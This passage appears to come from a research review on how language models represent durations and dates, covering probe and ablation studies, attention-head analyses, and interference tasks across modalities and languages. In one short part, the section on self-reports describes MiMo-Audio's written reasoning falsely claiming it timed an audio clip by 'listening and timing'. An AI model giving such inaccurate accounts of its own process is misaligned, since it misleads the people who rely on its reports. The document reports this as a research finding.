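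An angle of nearly 90 degrees is also weak evidence that a direction doesn't matter, because nearly all small subspaces are close to perpendicular in thousands of dimensions. The four directions in which hidden states vary most lie at 86.7 degrees to the causal subspace, almost as large an angle as the probe's directions, yet removing them lowered performance by 18.5 points. The evidence that the model does not need the probe's directions therefore comes mainly from the ablation.

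### An untrained network passes the same test

A date probe can score highly on an untrained network. Fadnavis and colleagues probed published copies of Pythia 1.4B from different stages of its training. The probe's R² was 0.956 before training and 0.998 at the end. Over the same period, a measure of how strongly the hidden states follow a yearly cycle rose from 0.002 to 0.063.

The untrained score is not very surprising, because random weights still give "March" and "April" different hidden states, just as they do for "minutes" and "hours", so a probe can learn a position for each month. A month covers only a twelfth of the circle, so a rule that recognised the month but ignored the day would reach an R² of about 0.98. The score of 0.981 in layer 1 of Gemma is hardly better than a probe could get from the name of the month alone. Testing on held-out dates did not prevent this, because the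 team split the data so that every month appeared in training.

### From dates to elapsed days

Fadnavis and colleagues also traced how Gemma might compute the number of days between two dates. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's hidden state separately. A head scores every earlier token and copies most from the tokens with the highest scores.

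For each of the 208 heads, the researchers calculated the score that each day of the year would give every other day, and averaged these scores by the gap between the days. In 24 heads one gap stood out clearly, and these gaps clustered around 30 and 61 days, or one and two months. The same gaps appeared in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and neither model showed a weekly pattern. Steps of one and two months can make up longer intervals. For example, the 99 days from 15 March to 22 June are two months (61 days), another month (31 days) and a week.

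Removing a single head had no effect, but removing the top ten lowered accuracy by 17.2 points. Most of the drop came from the heads in layers 11 and 12. Six heads in layers 23 to 25 had the same kind of pattern, yet removing them made almost no difference. Across all heads, the strength of the pattern was unrelated to a separate estimate of how much each head contributed to the answer (a rank correlation of 0.035). A clear pattern in a head is therefore no better evidence that the model uses the duration information than a high probe score is.

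The second part of the proposed mechanism is in the feed-forward networks of the last eight layers. In layer 19, the share of the network's output that lies along the date probe's directions is 4.3 times what chance predicts. In layer 20 that share drops, and the share along the causal subspace rises to 3.2 times chance. The researchers interpret this as the point where the model converts calendar position into elapsed time. Ablation gives some support. Removing a feed-forward network's output worsened predictions at every layer from 18 to 24, while removing the attention output in those layers made little difference on average.

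Several features in these layers also respond differently to months of different lengths. One in layer 22 has an average activation of 0.86 for 31-day months, 0.18 for 30-day months and 0 for February. Such features could correct for months that don't have 30 days. But removing them one at a time barely changed the predictions, and among 16,384 features per layer, some are likely to be inactive in February by chance.

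The account has gaps. A head cannot step from March to April to May because the question contains only two dates, with no tokens for those in between. At most, a head could register that the two dates are about one or two months apart. A simpler source of the peaks might be heads that match day numbers, since the same day number in neighbouring months, such as 15 March and 15 April, recurs after 28 to 31 days. The paper is also inconsistent about where the heads are, since one analysis finds none after layer 15 and another includes heads up to layer 25.

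No probe in the study was trained to predict elapsed days. The claim that late layers represent "how long" relies partly on a feature in layer 24 that raises the probability of words such as "weeks" and "days". It would be much better evidence to recover the number 99 from these layers and show that a patch from another question changes it to 30.

### What did the search break?

Fadnavis and colleagues trained their probe on calendar position, then tested whether the model needed that information to answer a question about duration. They repeated the analysis with probes for the month, season, quarter and day of the week, which are also calendar properties. The result therefore does not show that a model fails to use the information a duration probe reads.

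The ablation shows only that the model can do without these particular directions at this layer. The model must still get the dates from somewhere, because calculating the number of days between 15 March and 22 June requires them.

The token position the researchers chose for the intervention could explain this. They write that the ablation acts at the "pre-token position", apparently the last token before the answer, which in these questions is often "is". This early in the network, little information about the dates has reached that token, and most of it is still at the date tokens. Removing a date direction from "is" would then be harmless even if the model relied heavily on dates.

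The causal subspace also seems to be related to the word "is" as much as to time. The researchers compared it with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. In layer 1, the best-matching features respond to forms of "to be". In a question, the subspace accounts for about 5% of the hidden state's squared length at "January" and "April", but 11% at the final "is" and 13% at the space after a month's name. The evidence is mixed, because another comparison in the same paper matches the subspace most closely to the words "January", "February" and "March".

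The model's answers after the ablation are more informative, because none of them are whole numbers. If the ablation had removed only the date information, the model should still give a number of days, but the wrong one.

Removing the subspace also raised the correct answer's negative log probability by 69, which means that the probability fell by a factor of about 10³⁰. Guessing uniformly between 1 and 365 would give the correct answer a probability of 1 in 365. Even choosing at random from Gemma's whole vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens would give it a far higher probability than the ablated model does. The ablation therefore did more than erase a duration, and may have removed the signal that a number should come next.

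The amount removed from the hidden state also matters. The causal subspace accounts for 19% of a typical hidden state's length, compared with 4% for a random subspace with the same number of dimensions and 3% for the probe's directions. Removing the four directions of greatest variation, which the researchers chose without reference to any answer, did nearly half as much damage as removing the causal subspace. Random subspaces that account for 19% of the length would be a fairer control.

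### Does the ablation damage everything?

Fadnavis and colleagues applied the same ablation to 240 prompts unrelated to the calendar, to check whether their search had found a part of the model where ablation would harm performance on any task. Accuracy stayed at 100% on addition and on continuing a sequence of numbers, but fell from 37.5% to 27.5% on questions about how many items remain after some are removed. In a smaller test, the model's most likely next token stayed the same for all 20 arithmetic prompts, all 20 trivia questions, and 17 of 20 ordinary sentences.

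These controls are good evidence against the objection that ablation damages the model in general. The ablated model can still produce numbers, so the subspace can't simply be what lets it produce any number at all. The model probably doesn't need the subspace to process the word "is" in every context either. The loss on subtraction could even support the researchers' account, since finding the days between two dates also requires subtraction.

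The controls don't show whether the subspace encodes elapsed time or something else specific to these questions. Closer comparisons would help. For example, "The number of pages between page 15 and page 22 is" has the same form but doesn't involve the calendar, and "The number of days in a week is" has a duration as its answer but needs no calculation. Questions such as "Which lasts longer, a film or a football match?" would test duration without dates. If the subspace represents duration in general, removing it should worsen the answers to these questions too.

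The same search also found subspaces whose removal reduced accuracy on other tasks, from 100% to 32% on single-digit addition and from 20% to 0% on questions about moving along a number line. Removing the probe's directions harmed neither task. Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the gap between the information a probe can read and the information the model uses is general. But a method that maximises damage will find damage in most tasks, and the addition test used only 25 prompts. The usual form of alignment search would test the claim better because it has to produce a specific new answer.

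### Numbers, dates and times of day

Cacioli studied numbers rather than durations, and changed a hidden state by adding to it only along a probe's direction for the logarithm of magnitude. The direction came from hidden states for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000. Llama-3-8B had to choose the larger of two expressions, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and answered 78.6% of these questions correctly.

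In layer 5 of Llama, the change shifted the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about 4.1 times as much as equally large changes in ten random directions. In layer 23, where the hidden states fit a logarithmic scale best, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random changes. Cacioli concludes that the model does not necessarily use the best-fitting arrangement to compare numbers.

This difference between layers was much smaller in Mistral, where the shift was 2.9 times random in layer 13 and 2.3 times random in layer 22. The analysis was also exploratory. The preregistered test had used plain numerals, which both models compared almost perfectly, so the intervention had little room to change their answers. The probe's direction was one of many that fit the 26 numbers equally well, and Cacioli tested no others. For layer 23, the paper gives the shift as 0.001 in a table and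 0.011 in the text, and only 0.011 matches the reported ratio.

Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the subspace that their supervised maps had identified. If *W* projects hidden states onto the map, the new hidden state is

*x*′ = *x* + *W*⁻¹ε

where ε is noise with as many dimensions as the map. They did this at the last token of the time expression in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B, on questions about which of three people did something first, who was born in a given season, and who did something in a given part of the day. Noise in just two dimensions lowered accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

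A supervised map is a kind of probe, so this result appears to conflict with the harmless ablation in Gemma. But the two experiments used different models and questions, and noise can move a hidden state to values that ablation cannot produce. The most important difference may be where they intervened. Tiblias and colleagues added noise at the date's own token, before the model had copied the date elsewhere, whereas the Gemma ablation apparently acted at the end of the question.

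Token position could also explain the difference between early and late layers. Tiblias and colleagues found that noise did less damage in later layers and suggest that the information had already spread to other tokens by then. If so, a late intervention on a number or date can fail even though the model used that information earlier. The late layers in Cacioli's work might therefore be inert only at the tokens that the intervention changed.

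Tokenisation also influences how much the noise affects the answers. The noise affected questions about times of day least. The researchers explain that they disturbed only the last token of a time such as 19:37, which holds the minutes, while the hour was usually enough to answer the question. The same problem would arise with a duration such as "2 hours and 15 minutes", or with a Greek unit that takes more tokens than its English equivalent.

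Neither Llama 3.2 3B nor Cacioli's models beat chance on questions about durations, so intervening on these models would have revealed little about how a model reaches correct answers. The strongest models of late 2026 should be better subjects, but researchers need access to a model's hidden states, which in practice requires open weights.

In the three Llama models that scored above chance overall, tasks with a better-fitting map also had higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.51). This is one indirect sign that organised hidden states help the models answer correctly. But an easy task could produce both a well-fitting map and correct answers without the map causing the answers.

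### Comparing causal subspaces between languages

If a probe transfers from English to Greek, duration can be read from the same direction in both languages. But suppose that the second number in a hidden state carries duration in both languages, while English answers depend on the third number and Greek answers on the fourth. The probe would transfer perfectly, even though the model used different directions to answer in each language. A probe could also fail to transfer because it picks up something specific to English, even though the model uses the same causal subspace in both languages. Researchers therefore have to compare the causal subspaces as well as the probes.

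A cross-language test involves finding a subspace with English questions and using it to patch Greek ones. If the subspace carries elapsed time in both languages, patching in a 30-day interval should change a Greek answer from 99 to 30. Ablation alone would be a poor test, because removing the English subspace could damage Greek answers simply by disrupting the model.

The search can find different subspaces even within one language. Five searches from different starting points in Gemma 2 2B gave four-dimensional subspaces 12 to 34 degrees apart. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, searches for 8 and 12 dimensions did not simply extend the four-dimensional subspace, and intervening on the subspaces they found disrupted the model's answers less. Apparently, intervening on any of several subspaces can disrupt the answer. English and Greek subspaces should therefore count as different only if they differ more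 than the subspaces from repeated English searches do.

A comparison between languages needs a baseline for the effect of rewording a question within one language. When Fadnavis and colleagues applied their subspace to differently worded English questions, accuracy fell by about half, from 17.5% to 8.5%. The same drop on a Greek translation would therefore not be evidence that language has an effect.

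Comparing separate models is even harder. Fadnavis and colleagues aligned the causal subspaces of Gemma and Qwen, then tried to repair the ablated Qwen model with information from Gemma. This recovered only 2.9% of the lost accuracy, not significantly more than with shuffled dates. The two models had the same preferred gaps of 30 and 61 days, so they may solve the problem similarly without sharing coordinates. If a similar transfer failed between an English model and a Greek one, it would therefore not show that their languages had made them different.

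Even the preferred gaps could vary between languages for reasons unrelated to metaphor. Fadnavis and colleagues predict that a model working with the Hebrew calendar would have gaps that match that calendar's months. English and Greek speakers use the same civil calendar, so comparing those two languages would better isolate the effect of wording.

The test for length and amount metaphors needs the same refinement. The lean defined earlier compares the duration direction with the length and amount directions across the whole hidden state, including parts that may not affect any answer. Researchers could first project all three directions onto the causal subspace by multiplying them by *U*ᵀ*U*, then recalculate the cosines. If English durations leaned towards length in the whole hidden state but not in the causal subspace, the metaphor would have shaped what a probe can read without affecting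 how the model works out a duration.

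## What can a model's behaviour show when its own reports are set aside?

Behavioural tests need only a model's answers, so outsiders can run them even on models whose hidden states companies don't release. It is hard to design a test where the answers depend on how the model represents time and not just on what people have written about it. The interference tasks managed this with people.

### A report is different from an answer

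Asking a model "How long did that take you?" calls for a report about itself, while asking "Which lasts longer, 90 seconds or two minutes?" gives it a task with a correct answer. The model usually lacks the information it needs for the report. Garikaparthi points out that writing 200 tokens of code might take a model 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a consumer one, and nothing in the prompt indicates which chip it is running on.

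The large overestimates that Garikaparthi reports came only from the two OpenAI models. Two smaller open models tended to underestimate, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration, and their estimates had no significant correlation with how long the tasks took. Asking for estimates after the tasks did not make them more accurate. GPT-4o seemed to give stock answers, estimating 42 seconds for tasks that had taken it 8 seconds and 30 seconds for multi-step tasks that had run for ten minutes.

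The models also had to choose which of two tasks would take them longer. In 11 of the pairs, the task labelled harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of them (p = .033). Garikaparthi concludes that its choices were based on apparent difficulty. The evidence is thin because this was the lowest score among four models and the times in a pair could be as close as 9.4 and 10.1 seconds. A model could also fail this test and still have accurate information about how long a film lasts.

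A model's written reasoning can also contain a false report. *SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models judge basic properties of sound, gives an example from MiMo-Audio. Asked whether a clip lasted longer than 2.4 seconds, the model wrote that "listening and timing" gave about 2.5 seconds and wrongly answered yes. It gave the same answer with its reasoning switched off, so its description of timing the clip is poor evidence of how it decided.

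Questions about how time feels are harder to classify. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) gave 14 models and 60 people pairs of short stories and asked which event felt longer. In one pair, Emily spends an evening doing chores in one story and watching a ceiling fan in the other. Psychological research predicts that the evening watching the fan feels longer to her. In pairs like this, people chose the predicted answer 70% of the time and the models chose it 84% of the time. Across five time illusions, the models chose the predicted answer an average of 17 percentage points more often than people did.

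This does not show that the models experience the illusions, since they could have learned from text what people find tedious. In 39% of the reasoning that Qwen3-32B wrote on the hand-edited questions, it mentioned psychological research or a named theory. When Bao and Srikumar removed words that named or evaluated the difference between the stories, the models' preference for Emily's empty evening weakened towards chance, though removing those words may also have weakened the contrast itself. A question about whether a long line seems to last longer would have the same problem, since a model's training text may describe the experiments with Greek and English speakers.

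### Poor answers can hide a good representation

Even on a task with a correct answer, a model's accuracy can understate what it represents. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models answered correctly 50 to 70% of the time, while a classifier trained on their hidden states scored 93.5 to 98.9%. The comparison favours the classifier, because the researchers trained it on the task but gave the models only one example. When they trained the models as well, the models' average accuracy rose from 57 to 92%.

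Cacioli found a similar gap for durations. Over 900 pairs, Llama-3-8B chose the longer duration 47.9% of the time and Mistral-7B 47.1%, about chance, although their hidden states arranged durations in an orderly way. The task mixed units, such as 1 year and 200 days, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing durations, as Cacioli acknowledges.

The prompt format can also cause a model to score at chance. In Cacioli's preregistered format, accuracy was 50% because the models favoured one position, so Cacioli labelled the options A and B. Even then, Mistral scored 50% on plain numerals such as 47 and 83, again because it favoured one position. Yet in the paper's intervention experiment, both models compared plain numerals almost perfectly. Cacioli attributes Mistral's failure to its training rather than to the format, but the intervention result makes that hard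 to accept.

An interference test can work even if the model's estimates of duration are all too high or too low, as long as they rise with the actual duration. If they don't rise, an effect of length is hard to interpret, because the model may be judging length instead of duration.

### What "nonlinguistic" can mean for a model

The nearest equivalent of the wordless human tasks for a text model is an input that conveys duration without duration words. The table lists the options, starting with those closest to ordinary text.

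| Input | What stands for duration | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols, such as a row of dashes | The number of symbols | A row with more dashes is both longer and greater in amount |
| Token counts and timestamps | The length of a text, or the gap between two clock readings | The model can calculate the answer |
| Altered token durations | The weight of each token inside the model | Such inputs never occur in training, and may change number rather than duration |
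| Audio and video, with or without pictures | How long a sound or movement lasts | Many systems sample few moments, and instructions still use words |

A researcher could write out the growing-line task for a text model as a list of clock readings, each followed by a longer row of dashes than the one before. But the model could subtract the first reading from the last and ignore the dashes. Without clock readings, the number of rows would have to stand for duration, and the model would be counting rows.

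### Text length against the clock

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* comes closest to an interference test in text. The researchers showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot responses of very different lengths and asked which response in each pair had taken longer to generate. With no other information, the models chose the wordier response 67 to 92% of the time. The researchers then added timestamps that either agreed with the text length or gave the longer text a shorter time. When the two conflicted, the correct answer was the shorter text, because its timestamps showed a longer time.

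| Model | Timestamps agree with length (% correct) | Timestamps contradict length | Contradiction, with token counts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.9 | 26.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 47.7 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.5 | 74.0 | 40.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96.6 | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| Llama 70B, trained to reason | 99.2 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| QwQ 32B, trained to reason | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

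Text length clearly interfered with the judgements of the first four models. Showing the token counts made length more prominent and the interference much stronger. The two reasoning models showed almost no interference, presumably because they calculated the durations from the timestamps. A test for metaphors therefore needs durations that the model must estimate rather than calculate.

Text length also confounds length with amount, since a 500-word answer is both longer than a 50-word one and contains more text. An English-like association between duration and length would therefore produce the same errors as a Greek-like association between duration and amount. Running the experiment in both languages would show whether text length interferes more in one of them, but not which metaphor was responsible.

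### Do models keep track of their own output?

A model could respond without words by producing output for a certain time, much as people in the human task waited between two mouse clicks. It would need some record of how much it had produced. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (Moon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found such a record in models summarising sentences. A small neural network given the output of Llama-2-7B's second-layer attention predicted how many tokens the model had generated, with an R² of up to 0.99.

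That score is not surprising, because a model needs the position of each token to keep track of word order. The intervention is more informative. While the model was writing, Moon and colleagues multiplied a few of the hidden units most related to length by a constant. Negative constants produced longer summaries, and positive ones produced shorter summaries when the prompt specified the length in detail. Changing the units least related to length had little effect.

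Models also represent how much of a response is left to write. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict this remaining length. On ordinary-language datasets, the probes' error was 12% to 43% lower than that of a statistical baseline. When a model wrote "Wait", a sign that it was about to revise its reasoning, the probes' prediction rose by more than 70 tokens on average, while the baseline's fell by 0.7. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B lengthened its answers to maths problems, and subtracting it shortened them.

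A researcher could ask a model to repeat a neutral symbol for as long as a line had lasted, and use the number of symbols as its estimate. But a number of tokens doesn't correspond to a fixed time, since a hundred tokens take 2 seconds at 50 tokens per second and 10 seconds at 10 tokens per second. A longer estimate would also be a longer string with more symbols in it, so the response could introduce the associations with length and amount that the test is meant to measure.

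### Half an apple

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, changed the duration of the tokens themselves. Ordinarily, each token counts as one step. The researchers allowed a token to last for half a step, or any other fraction, by changing how attention combines information from different tokens:

output = Σₖ *dₖ* e^(*sₖ*) *vₖ* / Σₖ *dₖ* e^(*sₖ*)

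Here *sₖ* is the attention score of token *k*, *vₖ* is the information copied from it, and *dₖ* is its duration. Setting every *dₖ* to 1 gives ordinary attention, so the method works on existing models without retraining.

In one test, Llama-3-8B read a sentence consisting of the word "apple" four times and had to say how many fruits the sentence mentioned. As the researchers shortened the four tokens, the most likely answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Across 200 counting tasks, several models gave on average 190% more distinct answers than they would have if the count had depended only on the number of tokens.

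The way attention is calculated offers a simple explanation. Suppose each full-length "apple" has a weight of 1 and all the other tokens together have a weight of 4. Four full-length apples receive 4/8 of the attention. Four half-length apples have a total weight of 2, so they receive 2/6, the same share as two full-length apples. Apart from the tokens' positions, the model gets almost the same information from four half-length apples as from two full-length ones, so "2" is a natural answer.

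Marro and colleagues use "duration" in a technical sense and asked "how many?", so their experiment shows that attention weight can act as an amount, but not that the model treats a shortened token as a brief event. To test that, a researcher could shorten the tokens in a description of a meeting and ask the model how long the meeting lasted. If the estimate fell, the researcher would still have to rule out that the model had merely processed less information about the meeting.

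### Can models judge the duration of what they hear and see?

Audio gives a model a stimulus with a real duration. Sun and colleagues tested 36 systems on duration, using single clips and pairs of clips. People were right 92% of the time and the best system, Qwen3-Omni, was right 77% of the time, but most systems were close to chance. People did better comparing two clips (100%) than judging one (83%), whereas Qwen3-Omni did worse on pairs (73%) than on single clips (80%).

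The problem seems to arise after the sound enters the model. In these systems, an audio encoder turns the sound into a numerical representation and passes it to a language model. Sun and colleagues trained small probes on the encoders of eight systems and could typically recover duration with more than 60% accuracy, even where the complete systems scored near 50%. Yuchi and colleagues found the same pattern for numbers.

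Abbood, Fu and Collier (2026), in *Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked models to name well-known tunes played at speeds from 40 to 3,600 milliseconds per note. In an earlier experiment, the median range in which people recognised the tunes was 160 to 1,280 milliseconds per note. When a tune is slow enough, most people hear separate notes instead of a melody. The speed at which recognition fails gives an estimate of this limit, so no one has to judge a duration.

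None of the 21 models recognised the tunes reliably without labelled examples in the prompt. With examples, seven did well enough for the main test, and most of those performed best at speeds within the human range. But the examples used 320 milliseconds per note, and when the researchers changed that speed, the models' best speed changed with it, so the apparent human-like limit was mostly an effect of the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, with about 80% accuracy even on the slowest tunes.

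The titles also affected the answers. Several models chose "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" too often, perhaps because it was common in their training data. Replacing the titles with codes such as "D4" reduced this bias and raised peak accuracy from about 50% to more than 60%. Words in the response options can therefore distort a test even when the stimulus contains no words. In an interference task, options such as "long" and "short" would be a bigger problem, because those words are part of the hypothesis.

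Video models have more trouble with time. *Time Blindness* (2025) used videos whose content is visible only in how the frames change. People recognised the content more than 95% of the time at 20 to 30 frames per second, while GPT-4o and three Qwen models scored 0% at every frame rate. A growing line is an easier stimulus, because each frame shows its current length. *Seeing Fast and Slow* (2026) reports that general video models often misjudge playback speed, but that a model trained for the task detected speed changes with 92% accuracy. Videos therefore do contain usable information about speed, and the strongest models of late 2026 may use it better than the older models in these tests.

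Only one of these video tests compares languages, and it mainly concerns whether actions are finished. *Deep Temporal Reasoning in Video Language Models* (Loginova and Ortega Loguinova, 2025) uses a dataset called *Perfect Times*, in which models watch everyday scenes and answer multiple-choice questions in English, Italian, Russian or Japanese. A typical question asks what a person was doing while holding a book. Some wrong options name the right action in the wrong verb form, such as "opened" instead of "was opening".

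People answered 93% of the questions correctly, but no model reached 50%. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, scored 47% in Russian and 43% in each of the other languages. Qwen2-VL did better in Italian (42%) than in English (35%). LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 33% in English but about 26% in the other languages, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Loginova and Ortega Loguinova link the results in each language partly to how that language marks completed actions. Because the answers depend on grammar, the scores reveal little about how models represent length in seconds, but they do show that a model's general ability can vary considerably with the language of the question.

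### A growing-line task for a model

No published study appears to have given a model the growing-line or filling-container task, though both are fairly simple to adapt to video. A researcher would generate videos with the same combinations of duration and length or fullness as in the human experiments. The model would watch one video at a time and estimate either its duration or the final length or fullness. It could give durations in seconds, as audio models do in *BLAB* (2025), a benchmark of long recordings.

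Each video should go into a fresh conversation. People see all the lines in one session and can compare each with those before it, but earlier examples may influence a model even more, as the melody experiment showed. To analyse the answers, the researcher fits

estimate = *a* + *b* × duration + *c* × length

where *b* shows how well the model tracks duration and *c* is the interference slope. For containers, the number of pixels filled replaces length. Dividing *c* by *b* makes models of different ability easier to compare. Suppose a model's estimates rise by only 0.2 seconds per second of actual duration, and by 0.4 milliseconds per pixel. A line that is 200 pixels longer then adds only 80 milliseconds to the estimate, but that is as much as another 400 milliseconds of actual duration would add.

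Since models can do thousands of trials, a researcher could also add lines that grow upwards, containers that fill sideways, and containers of different widths. This would show whether a difference between lines and containers comes from the contrast between length and amount, or from direction or the area that changes colour.

### How many frames does the model see?

A video model usually receives a selection of still frames. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) describes a set-up in which Gemini received about one frame per second and Qwen two. At one frame per second, lines shown for 3 and 3.5 seconds in the human task could look the same to the model. Making every display ten times longer would give 10 to 50 frames per display, but much longer displays would cause other errors. *Not in Sync* (2025) tested how accurately audio models locate events in time and found an average bias of more than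 21 seconds in two-minute recordings.

Models also differ in whether they receive the times of the frames. *Caved or Convinced* (2026) describes models that get only a list of frames, others that get each frame's time as text or in the video's metadata, and Qwen2.5-VL, which encodes time in the frames' positions. If a model gets only a list of ten frames from a 10-second video and ten from a 20-second video, it has no information about which video lasted longer. If it gets the times as text, it can subtract to find the duration. Encoding time in positions suits the task best because it provides the information without stating the answer.

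At a fixed frame rate, longer videos have more frames, so a model could judge duration by counting them. An experiment can separate duration from frame count by showing the same 20-second line with 20 frames in some trials and 40 in others, and including the number of frames as a predictor in the equation. Counting frames, like silent naming in people, could hide interference but not create it.

Audio could avoid part of this problem, since some models process sound in chunks of about 160 milliseconds, according to Abbood and colleagues. Researchers could play a tone to a model that accepts both sound and images while showing it a still picture of a line or a partly filled container. The model would get finer information about duration, and it could not infer duration from speed because nothing would move. But the tone and the picture would be largely unrelated, so any interference might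 be weaker.

### Scoring the response

A model asked for seconds may answer "3" to almost every video, which would hide a small effect. The probabilities it gives to each possible answer are a more sensitive measure. Suppose a model shown a short line gives "3" a probability of 70% and "4" a probability of 30%, so its average estimate is 3.3 seconds. For a longer line shown for the same time, it gives "3" a probability of 60% and "4" a probability of 40%, so the average is 3.4 seconds. The most likely answer is "3" both times, but the average has risen by 100 milliseconds. If a company does not reveal the probabilities, researchers can estimate them by asking the model the same question many times.

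A model could choose between two videos instead of giving a number, but this choice has its own biases. Bao and Srikumar averaged over both orders of the stories because many models favoured one position. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), which uses videos in slow motion, at normal speed and in time-lapse, balances how often each letter is the correct answer for a similar reason.

A model that generates video could in principle give a timed response by drawing a line that grows for as long as the original line did. *Motion Without State* (2026) suggests that current generators are unsuitable for this. In three of the four models it tested, the same event took 2.35 to 2.69 times as long when the requested clip was 8 seconds instead of 3, close to the 2.67 ratio of the clip lengths. The drawn line's duration would therefore mostly reflect the clip length the researcher requested.

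### Separating metaphor from ability in a language

To compare prompt languages, the researcher subtracts the container slope from the line slope in each language, then subtracts the Greek difference from the English one. For the people tested in 2026, this gives (1.56 − 0.54) − (0.60 − 1.16) = 1.58. The phrasing account predicts a positive value in a model too, while the shared-structure account predicts zero.

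But the value can also be positive because the model understands Greek less well. Suppose a model has the English pattern in both languages, but its weaker understanding of Greek instructions halves both slopes, from 1.56 and 0.54 to 0.78 and 0.27. The result is then 1.02 − 0.51 = 0.51, even though the same association is stronger in both languages. If the model's sensitivity to duration has also halved, dividing each slope by *b* removes the difference. The most convincing result would be for lines to interfere more under English instructions and containers more under Greek ones, because a uniform loss of ability cannot produce that reversal.

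Trials in which the model estimates length or fullness provide another check. If its length estimates are as accurate in Greek as in English, it can follow the Greek instructions and process the lines equally well in both languages. The researcher should also test a judgement for which the two languages have no known difference in metaphor, such as brightness.

### Is there an equivalent of verbal suppression?

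The instructions bring language back into the task, and Bylund and Athanasopoulos found that a single word for duration could change people's results. A researcher could use neutral words such as the Spanish *duración* in some trials and only an hourglass icon in others, after checking that the model understands the icon. Without words in the prompt, the researcher could compare models with different training languages but not different prompt languages.

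In people, repeating a string of letters occupies inner speech. The obvious equivalent in a model is to switch off its written reasoning and require an immediate answer. This would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, since only MiMo-Audio clearly benefited from reasoning among the three systems that Sun and colleagues tested in both modes. But it removes only the words the model writes, and the model's hidden states could still represent the word "long" while it processes the video. Asking it to write random letters before answering has the same weakness, because the model can process the video before it writes the first letter.

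With an open model, a researcher could also ablate the directions that distinguish "long" from "short" in ordinary sentences. If lines still interfered with duration more than containers did, the effect would not depend on those directions. If the interference disappeared, the ablation might have removed the model's representation of the word or of the line's length, because English-trained models may represent both in the same place. The length-estimation trials would help distinguish these cases, since a model that had lost only the word should still be able to estimate the line's length.

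## Does one multilingual model represent time alike in different languages?

If a model judges duration differently under Greek and English prompts, it may represent duration differently in the two languages, or it may have been trained on less Greek. Comparing hidden states can help separate these explanations, because a single model uses the same coordinates for every language. The closest comparisons so far concern calendar years and historical periods. Others concern grammar, the difficulty of maths problems and whether a question has a false premise. These last three properties have no known connection to metaphors for time, so comparing them shows how much agreement between languages to expect in general.

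### Calendar years in five languages

The largest comparison is the March 2026 study by Bhatia and colleagues, who translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa and had native speakers correct the translations. They wrote the dates in four formats per language, some of which use the Islamic or the traditional Chinese lunar calendar. They tested 20 models on the resulting 15,000 questions. In one question, a tower takes exactly 14 years to build, starting on 27 December 2000, and the model has to work out when it was finished.

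Such questions state a duration, but the researchers did not examine how the models represented it. They measured how badly each tokeniser broke up the dates and how neatly the hidden states arranged calendar years. Their fragmentation score is

*F* = 0.2*S* + 0.2*D* + 0.1*N* + 0.5*θ*

*S* is 1 if the tokeniser splits a meaningful part of the date, such as the year, and *D* is 1 if it loses a separator, such as a hyphen. *N* measures the extra tokens, and *θ* measures how far the token pattern differs from an ideal split into day, month and year. The weights come from five graduate students' ratings of how badly tokenisers had broken up 100 dates.

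With Gemma 3's tokeniser, the German "10. Oktober 2034" scores 0.50 and the Hausa "Oktoba 10, 2034" scores 0.78. The broken month name may not explain the whole gap, because the English "October 10, 2034" scores 0.53 and "10 October 2034" scores 0.75, although the tokeniser keeps "October" whole and splits the digits the same way in both.

To see how a model arranges years, the researchers averaged its hidden states for each year from 1990 (*h₁*) to 2024 (*h₃₅*), separately for each language. They then averaged the 34 steps from one year to the next:

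Δ = (1/34) Σᵢ (*hᵢ₊₁* − *hᵢ*) = (*h₃₅* − *h₁*) / 34

Δ is the language's "forward in time" direction. The second expression follows because every year except the first and last is added once and subtracted once. The direction therefore depends only on 1990 and 2024, so it cannot show whether the years between them are in order.

A separate measure, linearity, is the R² of a linear probe that predicts the year, month or day. A probe can fit 35 years as easily as Cacioli's 26 numbers, so this score is informative only when tested on years the probe was not trained on.

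Bhatia and colleagues used two-dimensional plots to compare how a Qwen 3 model represents years in different languages. In an early layer, the years separate by language. By layer 21, the English, German and Chinese years form nearly straight lines, while the Hausa years remain in a curved cluster. In the last layer, the languages move apart again. But straight lines in several languages can run in different directions. In the earlier toy model, the Greek durations at (5, 0), (6, 0) and (7, 0) form a straight line at right angles to the English one. The researchers did not measure how closely the languages' forward directions agree, but they already have the data to do so by calculating the cosine between them.

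In the main result, models with higher linearity answered more questions correctly in English (a correlation of 0.77) and Chinese (0.75), but the link was weaker in German (0.44) and Arabic (0.34) and almost absent in Hausa (0.10). Higher fragmentation went with lower accuracy, especially in Hausa and Arabic. On date arithmetic, the correlation was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. A regression on 285,000 answers confirmed that linearity was the stronger predictor of accuracy in the three high-resource languages (English, Chinese and German), while fragmentation was stronger in Arabic and Hausa.

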